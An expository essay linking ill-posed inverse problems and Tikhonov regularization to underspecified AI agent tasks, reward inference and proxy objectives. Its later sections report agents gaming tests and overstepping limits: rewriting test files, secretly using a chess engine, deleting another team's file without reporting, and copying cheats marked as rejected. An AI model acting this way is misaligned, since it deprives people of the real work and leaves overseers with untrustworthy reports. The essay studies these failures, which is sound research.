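# Ill-posed objectives and regularization in underspecified AI tasks

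## Ill-posed problems and what regularization does

An ill-posed problem has no solution, several solutions, or a solution that changes sharply when the data change slightly. Regularization makes such a problem solvable by adding a preference among the possible answers. Both ideas come from the mathematics of measurement, where engineers use them to sharpen blurred photographs and to reconstruct the inside of a body from X-rays. They may also help with underspecified tasks given to AI agents, which are systems that work by running commands, editing files and operating other software.

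Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to delete a project's stale branches, which are parallel copies of the code used to try out changes. The request doesn't say what counts as "stale", whether that includes a colleague's half-finished work, or whether to delete the copies on the shared server too. Several different deletions would satisfy the request, but the programmer would be happy with perhaps one of them. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 families of such routine jobs and phrased each in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague ("the old one"), while keeping the software environment and the correct action fixed. When the wording was vague, the agents mostly guessed. Depending on the agent and model, they touched something they should have left alone or went further than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

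Underspecified AI tasks may be ill-posed in the mathematical sense. If they are, regularization might explain why several safety measures work when they do: optimizing less hard, penalizing departures from ordinary behaviour, penalizing side effects, and falling back on cautious defaults. The comparison is tempting because mathematicians have spent sixty years proving theorems about what adding a preference among solutions can and cannot achieve.

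The *intended objective* is what the person who set the task wants, including what they did not state. The *proxy objective* is the stated instruction, reward or test that the AI system actually optimizes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the two. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. One model predicts human steering slightly better than another on wide, empty roads but responds worse to rare hazards. Because hazards are rare, they barely affect the average imitation score, so this model can score higher on the proxy while being catastrophically less safe. Scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended objective is called *reward hacking*.

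A task is *underspecified* when several behaviours satisfy its instructions, rewards or tests but the person would value those behaviours very differently. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) similarly calls a query underspecified when the query and its context together fail to determine a unique intended sequence of actions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart the permitted behaviours can be. They took 48 agent tasks and blurred or removed the constraints, such as rules about which files the agent may open, but still judged every run against the original constraints. Task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, while compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

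### Inverse problems and Hadamard's conditions

In many sciences, researchers can observe only the effects of the thing they want to study. If $x$ is the unknown cause, $y$ is the observed effect and $F$ is the known rule that turns $x$ into $y$, then $y = F(x)$. The rule $F$ is called the *forward map*, and finding $x$ from $y$ is the *inverse problem*. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) introduces the subject with a standard example, an out-of-focus photograph. Here $x$ is the sharp scene, $F$ spreads the light of each point over its neighbours, and $y$ is the blurry picture. Recovering the scene from the picture is much harder than computing the picture from the scene, which only requires averaging.

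In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard described what a well-behaved problem should look like. In the modern version, a problem is *well-posed* if it meets three conditions:

1. A solution exists.
2. There is only one.
3. The solution changes continuously with the data, so that small changes in the data make only small changes in the answer.

A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed. (The third condition carries Hadamard's name a little generously. According to Benning and Burger (2017), in *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems*, he did not formulate it clearly, and it joined the other two as an equal only in later work.)

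A blurred photograph can fail all three conditions. Existence fails because the camera's sensor adds grain finer than any detail that gets through the blur, so no scene, once blurred, would match the photograph exactly. People usually accept the scene whose blurred version comes closest, which is called a least-squares solution.

The solution is not unique when the forward map discards information. Melnyk and Neumayer give the example of converting a greyscale picture to black and white by turning pixels of at least half brightness white and the rest black. Many greyscale pictures produce the same black-and-white one, so no method can tell from the result alone which of them was the original.

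Continuity is the subtlest of the three conditions, and deblurring a picture shows how it can fail. A picture can be treated as a sum of ripples, some broad and some fine. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) blur of width $s$ multiplies a ripple of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$, which is roughly 1/3000 for a ripple whose wavelength is about 1.6 times $s$. Undoing the blur means multiplying that ripple by 3000, along with any noise at the same frequency. For finer ripples the multiplier grows without limit. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, point out that this amounts to running the heat equation backwards, like working out where the hot spots were on a metal rod that is now lukewarm. They write that in many practical linear problems, continuity is the first of the three conditions to fail.

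### One equation, two unknowns

The failure of uniqueness is easiest to see in an example small enough to solve by hand. Two unknown numbers add up to ten:

$$x_1 + x_2 = 10.$$

Every pair of the form $(5+t,\ 5-t)$ fits the data, which fix the sum but not the difference. Moving along $(1,-1)$ changes the answer without changing anything observable. The set of all such changes is the *null space* of the forward map.

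One way to settle on an answer is to take the *minimum-norm solution*, the one closest to zero. The squared length of $(5+t,\ 5-t)$ is $50 + 2t^2$, which is smallest at $t=0$, so the minimum-norm solution is $(5,5)$. Clason (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, proves that a linear problem has exactly one minimum-norm solution whenever it has a best-fitting solution. Every best-fitting solution is the sum of a part that the data determine and a part in the null space. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the shortest solution is the one whose null-space part is zero.

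Now suppose the truth was $(9,1)$. The minimum-norm answer, $(5,5)$, fits the data perfectly but is off by four in each coordinate. Both points satisfy the equation, so $(5,5)$ was chosen only because of the preference for short answers.

The preference can also be for solutions close to a *reference point* $x_0$ other than zero, chosen as a prior guess at the answer. With $x_0 = (8,0)$, the closest solution is $(9,1)$, which is exactly right. With $x_0 = (0,8)$, it is $(1,9)$, which is about as wrong as the guess itself but looks more certain. In both cases the procedure adds one to each coordinate to bring the sum to ten and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The data correct only the part of the guess that they measure, and the rest carries over into the answer.

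### Two equations that nearly coincide

Having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a usable answer. Consider

$$x_1 + x_2 = 2, \qquad x_1 + 1.001\,x_2 = 2.001.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.001\,x_2 = 0.001$, so the solution is $(1,1)$. If the last number is 2.002 instead, subtracting gives $0.001\,x_2 = 0.002$, and the solution is $(0,2)$. A 0.05% change in one measurement changes $x_1$ from 1 to 0 and $x_2$ from 1 to 2.

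The two equations measure almost the same thing. They determine the sum of the unknowns well, but they determine the difference only through the small gap between 1 and 1.001. The *singular value* for a direction is how strongly the forward map responds to a change in that direction. Here it is about 2 for changes in the sum and about 0.0005 for changes in the difference. Inverting the map divides by the singular values, so an error in the data can become 2000 times larger in the answer.

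Strictly, this small system is well-posed, because its answer changes continuously with the data. But the answer changes very steeply, so the system is called *ill-conditioned*. True discontinuity requires infinitely many dimensions, as with functions or idealized images. Clason gives the example of computing the slope of a measured curve. If a very fast ripple of height $\delta$, namely $\delta \sin(kt/\delta)$, is added to the curve, the slope is wrong by as much as $k$, and $k can be any number, however small $\delta$ is. He also notes that whether the problem is well-posed depends on how errors are measured. If a "small" error had to be small in slope as well as in height, the problem would be well-posed, but only by assuming that someone had already measured the slope. For instructions to an AI system, there is no obvious way to measure the size of an error.

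### Tikhonov's method

The best-known repair is due to the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Write the equations as $Ax = y$, with $A$ for the forward map. Instead of solving them exactly, one chooses the $x$ that minimizes

$$\|Ax - y\|^2 + \alpha \|x\|^2 .$$

The first term is the misfit, the squared distance between the data $x$ would have produced and the observed data. The second is the penalty, which grows with the size of $x$. The *regularization strength* $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the misfit. For any $\alpha > 0$ there is exactly one minimizer, $x = (A^{\top}A + \alpha I)^{-1}A^{\top}y$, where $A^{\top}$ is the transpose of $A$ and $I$ is the identity matrix.

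With $\alpha = 0.01$, the two nearly coinciding equations behave as follows.

| Last number in the data | Exact solution | Tikhonov solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2.001 | (1, 1) | (0.9973, 0.9978) |
| 2.002 | (0, 2) | (0.9975, 0.9980) |

The exact solution moves by about 1.4, while Tikhonov's moves by about 0.00035, some four thousand times less. In each direction, exact inversion multiplies the data by $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the singular value, and Tikhonov's method multiplies them by $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\alpha)$. The two factors nearly agree for the sum, which is measured well ($\sigma$ is about 2), so Tikhonov's method keeps it almost unchanged. For the poorly measured difference, where $\sigma$ is about 0.0005, the factor drops from 2000 to 0.05, and the method discards almost all of it.

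The second row of the table shows a drawback of regularization. If 2.002 was an accurate reading, the true solution was $(0,2)$, but Tikhonov's method still returned something very close to $(1,1)$. That answer also fits the equations slightly worse, missing each by about 0.005. Whether this error is acceptable depends on how much one trusts the last digit of the reading, and rules for setting $\alpha$ are meant to make this judgement systematic.

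Applied to the earlier example, $x_1 + x_2 = 10$, the method gives $x_1 = x_2 = 10/(2+\alpha)$, which approaches the minimum-norm solution $(5,5)$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. The same penalty can therefore select one solution from many and make an unstable solution less sensitive to small changes in the data. These are separate effects, and anyone arguing that regularization helps with an AI task should specify which one they mean.

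Phillips published a similar approach for integral equations in 1962, and Tikhonov's paper followed in 1963, so many texts call the method Tikhonov–Phillips regularization. Statisticians developed much the same idea under the name ridge regression. Benning and Burger relate that Tikhonov first dealt with instability by restricting the search to a bounded set of candidates, for example all $x$ within a certain distance of zero. With a suitable choice of $\alpha$, penalizing distance from zero gives the same result as imposing this limit.

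### Three ways to read the penalty

Replace $\|x\|^2$ by $\|x - x_0\|^2$ and the formula covers reference points as well:

$$\|Ax - y\|^2 + \alpha \|x - x_0\|^2 .$$

On the simplest reading, the added term penalizes distance from $x_0$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the data must favor another solution to justify moving away. This reading involves no claim about the world. One could choose $x_0$ because it is safe or familiar, or because everyone can agree on it.

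The Bayesian reading is more committal. A *prior* is a weighting of the possible answers that is fixed before anyone sees the data. Suppose the errors in the measurements are Gaussian with variance $s^2$, and the prior is Gaussian too, centred on $x_0$ with variance $\tau^2$ in each coordinate. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, so the probability of $x$ after seeing $y$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|Ax-y\|^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\|x-x_0\|^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

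The most probable $x$ minimizes the negative of the exponent, which is Tikhonov's formula with $\alpha = s^2/\tau^2$. A squared penalty therefore corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and other penalties correspond to other priors. Schönlieb and Shumaylov write the general case as a prior proportional to $e^{-R(x)}$ for a penalty $R$. On this reading, the size of the errors and the spread of plausible answers determine $\alpha$. If the data in the example had errors of around 0.001 and plausible answers had a spread of around 1, the formula would give $\alpha = 0.000001$, ten thousand times weaker than the value used above. Changing the last number to 2.002 would then move the answer from $(1,1)$ to about $(0.8, 1.2)$, a fifth of the full jump, which seems a reasonable response to a change that might well be noise.

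The third reading treats regularization as a defense against errors in the data. Suppose we know only that the error is no larger than some bound $\delta$, not which errors are likely. The factor $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\alpha)$ never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{\alpha})$, whatever $\sigma$ is. With $\alpha = 0.01$ that ceiling is 5, so an error of 0.001 in the data can shift the answer by at most 0.005. Without regularization, the same error could shift it by 2. This guarantee holds even if $x_0$ is a terrible guess, because it limits only the effect of errors in the data, not the answer's distance from the truth.

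The formula is the same in all three cases, but the interpretations support different claims. Someone who defends a penalty as a prior has to argue that the prior is roughly right. A bound on the error is enough to defend the penalty as protection against error, but the conclusion is weaker. Arguments about AI safety measures tend to switch between these two defenses.

### What the added preference cannot supply

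Regularization selects an answer in the directions that the data do not measure, but it adds no information about those directions. If two numbers sum to ten, measuring the sum more precisely does not help distinguish $(5,5)$ from $(9,1)$. In the Bayesian version, after we observe the sum exactly, the uncertainty about the difference is as wide as it was under the prior.

The main theorem on the subject has the same limit. For a broad class of penalties in finite dimensions, Schönlieb and Shumaylov state that the regularized problem always has a unique solution, which depends continuously on the data. They also state that if the error in the data goes to zero and $\alpha$ shrinks with it at a suitable rate, the solution converges to the answer with the lowest penalty among all those that fit the error-free data. This is the true answer only if the true answer has the lowest penalty among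 them.

The choice of penalty matters a great deal, sometimes in ways its designer did not intend. Penalizing the squared slope of an image suppresses noise but also rules out sharp edges, which is a problem when the image is needed to find the outline of a tumour. Penalizing *total variation*, roughly the sum of all the jumps in brightness, allows edges. Yet Benning and Burger note that with noisy data it tends to produce flat patches even where the true image shades smoothly. The method favours a staircase over a smooth ramp, even though the two can have the same total variation.

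Regularization can work very well when the preference is right. If an image consists of a few uniform regions, total variation allows near-perfect reconstruction from a small fraction of the usual measurements, which is one way to shorten MRI scans. But the missing information comes from someone's knowledge of what such images look like, and the method helps only as far as that knowledge goes. Schönlieb and Shumaylov show an example from CT, which reconstructs images from X-rays. When the X-rays covered only a limited range of angles, a fully learned method scored better than its rivals on the standard measures of image quality while adding structures that were not in the object.

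### From reference points to reference policies

In AI tasks, the answer $x$ is usually a way of behaving. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. A *reference policy* $\pi_0$ is a trusted source of ordinary behaviour, such as human demonstrations or the model before further training, used as a baseline for measuring departures.

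In their tutorial on training language models from human judgements, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe a choice rule that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(s,a)] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is a reward, $D$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Set beside Tikhonov's formula, the reward takes the place of fit to the data, $\pi_0$ takes the place of $x_0$, and $\beta$ takes the place of $\alpha$. The resemblance is more than notation in at least one area. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) concerns diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and it uses a single objective of this form both for classical inverse problems, such as filling in a missing part of a picture, and for steering a model towards outputs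 that people prefer. Zeng and colleagues likewise compare learning a model of human preferences with reconstructing a signal from observed data.

The idea of an ill-posed problem fits everyday requests more loosely, because it isn't obvious what the unknown is. If we treat the intended objective as the unknown, the instruction is a poor measurement of it, and regularization is a guess about what people want. If we treat the behaviour as the unknown, the instruction is a condition it has to satisfy, and regularization is a preference about how to act while unsure.

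Either way, the same limit on unmeasured directions applies. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an image of a family having breakfast without saying what wood the table is made of. A model that stays close to its reference policy will presumably draw a common sort of table, which is fine for most users. But if the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table is what matters, and drawing a more typical one would not help, though asking the user about it might.

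## Why the same instructions and rewards fit many objectives

To treat a task as an inverse problem, let the unknown $x$ be the intended objective. The data $y$ are the information the AI system has about that objective, such as an instruction, a reward, a set of tests or some demonstrations. The forward map $F$ takes each objective to the data that a person with that objective would provide.

The comparison is only as precise as our knowledge of $F$. An engineer can measure how a lens spreads light by photographing a single point of light. We have no similar measurement, and no formula, for how a programmer's wants lead to the instruction "delete the stale branches", so the set of objectives that fit the instruction has no sharp boundary. For demonstrations, researchers do write down a formula for $F$, which makes the comparison exact enough to prove theorems about.

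### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward and searches for the policy that earns the most of it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, someone observes the policy and tries to work out the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions uses ranging from understanding animal behaviour to teaching machines tasks whose rewards are hard to write by hand.

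The simplest forward map assumes a perfect demonstrator, so that $F$ takes a reward and returns the best policy for it. Suppose there are finitely many states, each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, and a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For this setting Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Let $R$ list the reward in each state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for taking action $a$ instead. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$ and in every state,

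$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state, so the condition means that departing from the policy for one step cannot increase that total.

Setting $R = 0$ makes the left side zero, so the condition holds for any policy, because every behaviour is optimal when all of them earn nothing. The same is true of any constant reward. Doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits, and so does adding two rewards that fit.

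Choosing the minimum-norm solution doesn't help here, because the reward closest to zero is zero itself, which would mean that the demonstrator wanted nothing, whatever they did. Ng and Russell instead favoured rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and they subtracted a penalty proportional to the sum of the rewards' absolute values. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, this penalty encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states, and a larger penalty gives a simpler reward. If the penalty is large enough, the zero reward becomes the best choice again. The demonstrations support neither the preference for wide margins nor the preference for simple rewards. Ng and Russell noted that other heuristics might be useful, and later researchers turned to Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods.

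### A different reward with the same best policy

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, a robot is in either the hall or the kitchen, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. It earns 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen and 0 otherwise, with discount factor $\gamma = 1/2$. The best policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there, which earns $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$.

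Now pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its *potential*, and replace the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is known as *potential shaping*. With $\Phi = 0$ in the hall and $\Phi = 4$ in the kitchen, the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| hall to hall | 0 | 0 |
| hall to kitchen | 1 | 3 |
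| kitchen to kitchen | 1 | −1 |
| kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 |

The shaped reward ranks plans from the same starting state as the original reward does, even though it rewards arriving in the kitchen and penalizes staying there. From the hall, going to the kitchen and staying there earns $3 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 - \dots = 2$, as before, and staying in the hall forever still earns 0. From the kitchen, every plan earns 4 less than before. When we add up the discounted shaping terms along any path, the potentials of all later states cancel, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same for every plan that starts there.

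The cancellation doesn't depend on where the actions lead. The same behaviour is optimal under both rewards even if the building's layout changes, rooms are added or the floor becomes slippery, as long as $\gamma$ stays the same. If an AI system inferred the shaped reward when a person had the original one in mind, the person would have no reason to object to how the system acted on it.

### Ambiguity that matters when the surroundings change

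Suppose instead that crossing between rooms reduces the robot's reward by some amount $c$. An observer sees it cross to the kitchen and stay. Crossing and staying gives a total reward of $2 - c$, compared with 0 for remaining in the hall, so the observer learns only that $c$ is less than 2. A robot with $c = 0.5$ and a robot with $c = 1.5$ behave identically, so further observation would not tell them apart.

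Then someone starts carrying the robot back to the hall after every visit. Each trip now earns $1 - c$, so the robot with $c = 0.5$ keeps crossing, while the one with $c = 1.5$ stays where it is. An observer who had guessed the wrong $c$ from the earlier footage would have predicted every move correctly until then.

Watching the robot in the second household would show whether $c$ is above or below 1. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that, for one standard model of the demonstrator, combining information from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

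How much remains ambiguous also depends on how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Skalse and Abate work out the ambiguity for a perfect demonstrator and for two imperfect ones. One of the imperfect ones is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward the action leads to if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better action. In the first household with $\beta = 1$, such a robot would cross from the hall 68% of the time if $c = 0.5$ and 56% of the time if $c = 1.5$, so its error rate shows how much better crossing is than the alternative. A perfect demonstrator shows only which action is best, so its behavior is consistent with more reward functions than a fallible one's.

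For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, and for a related model based on maximum causal entropy, two changes to the reward remain undetectable even if we know the policy exactly: potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. In the original household, trying to stay in the hall never lands the robot in the kitchen, so its behaviour would be the same whether the reward for that event was 100 or −100. This ambiguity is harmless while the floor is level, but if the floor starts to tilt and one attempt in ten ends with the robot rolling into the kitchen, a reward of 100 makes trying to stay in the hall worth an average of 10 a step. Ng and Russell could not have found this ambiguity in their analysis because their rewards depended on the state alone.

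All of these results assume that we know how the demonstrator turns wants into actions. We know this only roughly for people, and Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that trying to learn a person's habits of error from the same behaviour makes the ambiguity worse. So even the best-understood case falls short of the textbook inverse problem, in which $F$ is given. Instructions in words are even further from that problem. Several objectives can still fit the same sentence, but the theorems that list the objectives fitting a demonstrator's behaviour don't apply.

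### Models that score alike and behave differently

Machine-learning researchers found the same non-uniqueness in systems with no explicit objective to infer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller, et al., 2020) examines why models that pass their tests so often perform disappointingly in use. It calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning fresh examples from the same source as the training data. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations.

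The researchers trained the same kind of model on the same data several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values. The resulting models scored about equally well on held-out data. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which check behaviour that ordinary scores don't cover, such as how a model does on particular groups of patients or on pictures with added noise. They did this for working systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In all of these areas, they found models that had similar held-out scores but performed differently on the stress tests, so the choice of seed could affect how well a model worked for some patients.

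The variation between retrained copies is the important part of the result. An older explanation for such failures is that the training data reward the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues cite an image model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. They call this a *structural* failure, and every retrained copy should show it. If the copies fail differently, the data did not make the failure unavoidable, and at least some of the difference comes from an arbitrary choice among equally good fits.

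This affects whether regularization can help. When several models fit equally well, preferring the sensible one need not reduce accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this is often so. In the ink example, the sensible model fits worse, so a preference that only chooses among equally good fits won't select it. Getting that model requires accepting a lower score, collecting different data, or removing the ink from the pictures.

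Deep-learning models of that period were mostly classifiers, and their hidden differences showed up as errors. Later work studies agents, which can differ more widely because they can choose among whole courses of action, including ones that interfere with the measurement.

### Tests that accept unintended solutions

A suite of ten tests checks a program on ten inputs. Any two programs that give the same outputs on those inputs get the same score, even if one sorts lists and the other only stores the ten expected answers. Adding more tests makes the second program longer and more awkward, but an agent that can edit the test file can make every test pass, however many there are.

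Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built programming tasks that an agent could either solve or cheat on. They looked for cheating with hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that judged the agent's work. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. This may be because the code itself usually reveals the cheating. For example, a stored list of answers is obvious to anyone who reads the program, even without running it on new inputs.

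How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the share of runs in which agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. On its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models and averages over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the other end with 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for that kind of uncertainty to explain.

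Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers keep so they don't have to rebuild them. The agent freed up space by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

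Since every model faced the same scenarios, the tasks did not force the models to cheat. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a choice among available solutions than a structural failure, though the analogy is imperfect because these models differ in far more than a random seed. A rate of 0.8% does not prove that the instructions were clear, because GPT-6.2 Astra may have learned in training to leave other people's files alone. In that case, its training would be a good reference point. The low rate does show that instructions plus ordinary training can be enough to find an acceptable solution nearly every time.

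### Ambiguous task or ignored intention

A system can also go wrong by pursuing something else when the intention is clear, so not every such case is a problem of non-uniqueness. One way to tell the difference is to keep the task and tools fixed and state the intention more clearly. If the system had misread an ambiguous request, the behaviour should largely stop. If it continues, the problem was not a lack of information about what the person wants.

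A chess experiment suggests that ambiguous instructions may explain some apparent reward hacking. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's Astra model played a strong chess program and scored only if it won. The prompt described this as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine available on the machine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning". The new prompt still didn't ban engines, but Astra used one in only 1 of 10 games and lost the other nine. If Astra had interpreted the first prompt as forbidding engines and used one anyway to score, it would probably have done the same under the second.

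Hoang concludes that a tool-using model might reasonably count its tools as part of its ability. This is partly persuasive, although the silence about the engine fits poorly with it. Effective wording was also hard to find. Hoang tried 41 versions, and with "Your own knowledge", one of the five most promising, the model still used the engine in 3 games in 10. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objected that the need for such precise wording is itself the danger, because people need to know before they ask that the system will do what they meant, and they can't try every phrasing first. Hoang and Long can both be right, since the prompt was ambiguous but most people would still have guessed that a test of someone's chess doesn't include letting a machine play.

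Other evidence is harder to attribute to ambiguity. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, varied the wording of a task on which a model reward hacked in 80% of runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%, and asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. That last request is close to an instruction to solve the inverse problem properly, and it did not help. These were older models, and current ones may respond better, as Astra did at chess.

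Prohibitions can also fail. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking exercises that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with a defined scope and written rules. Every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time. Across 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI says this may sometimes have been genuine misunderstanding. But AISI also found cases where a model questioned in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead.

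The most direct way to test whether ambiguity excuses cheating is to give agents feedback on the cheat itself. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Their cheating was arguably defensible, because the instructions came close to making the tests the objective. Vaid then showed other agents a teammate's cheat and changed only its label. Nearly all copied a cheat marked as accepted, which was reasonable because the label suggested that such work was wanted. But most also copied a cheat marked as rejected. The rejection ruled out the interpretation under which the cheat was acceptable, so ambiguity about the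 task is a poor excuse for those agents.

The ambiguity plausibly arose earlier, in training. Whenever a grader judged correctly, doing the task and satisfying the grader earned the same reward, so the training data could not distinguish the two objectives. Satisfying the grader earned more if it accepted a cheat, such as the skin-lesion model's reliance on the ink. Rogero reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, which gave OpenAI's o3 model conflicting beliefs about what its users and its grader wanted. The model favoured what it believed the grader wanted, and did so increasingly as training went on. A user can clarify an ambiguous request by rewriting the prompt, but cannot correct the rewards that trained the model whose approval to seek.

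## When a small error in the objective causes a large failure

Suppose an agent can install a software update tonight, which scores 10.00 on its proxy objective, or replace the billing system first, which scores 9.99. If the second score rises by 0.02, an agent that picks the best-scoring plan switches to completely different work. The chosen plan doesn't change continuously with the scores, so the choice fails Hadamard's third condition.

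This resembles the two nearly coinciding equations, where a tiny change in the data moved the answer from $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$. The aim there was to find the true $x$, so a jump in the answer meant a large error. But a person who sets a task cares more about how good the plan is than about which plan it is. If both scores are nearly right, the two plans are about equally good, and switching between them does almost no harm.

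### A bound on the loss

Let $V(a)$ be the intended value of plan $a$ and $P(a)$ its proxy score, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for any available plan. Let $a^*$ be the plan with the highest intended value and $\hat a$ the one with the highest proxy score. Then

$$V(\hat a)\ \ge\ P(\hat a)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ P(a^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ V(a^*)-2\varepsilon .$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest score. Choosing by the proxy therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$.

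For example, suppose the proxy's scores can be off by at most $\varepsilon = 0.5$. One plan is worth 10 but scores 9.5, and another is worth 9.1 but scores 9.6. The agent picks the second and loses 0.9, just under the limit of $2\varepsilon = 1$. The limit is twice $\varepsilon$ because the proxy can score the best plan too low and another plan too high.

Some large errors in the objective are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

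If the plan that scores highest on the proxy is worth 10 less than the best plan, the proxy must be wrong by at least 5 on one of those two plans. But it can still be accurate on average and on every plan that anyone has tested.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

Suppose a thousand plans are all worth exactly 0, and each score contains a random Gaussian error with standard deviation 1. The errors average about zero, but the highest score will be around 3.2, so choosing the plan with the highest score selects the one with the largest positive error.

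If the plans also differ in real value, a high score reflects some of each. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split for independent Gaussian values and errors. With both averaging zero, a plan that scores $p$ is worth on average

$$p \times \frac{\text{variance of the values}}{\text{variance of the values}+\text{variance of the errors}} .$$

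When the true value and the proxy's error have equal variance, a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The proxy score is too high, but plans with higher scores are still better on average, so searching harder helps. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of error cannot by itself make the true value fall. Heavy-tailed errors can behave differently, even under a KL penalty.

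The true value falls only if the errors are concentrated among the top-scoring plans. For example, an agent might try $n$ plans and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called *best-of-n*. Suppose the true values of ordinary plans are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their proxy scores equal their true values. One plan in 10,000 is broken, perhaps because it deletes the tests it was supposed to pass. A broken plan scores 6 but is worth −5.

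| Plans tried | Chance of finding a broken one | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.2 | −1.7 |
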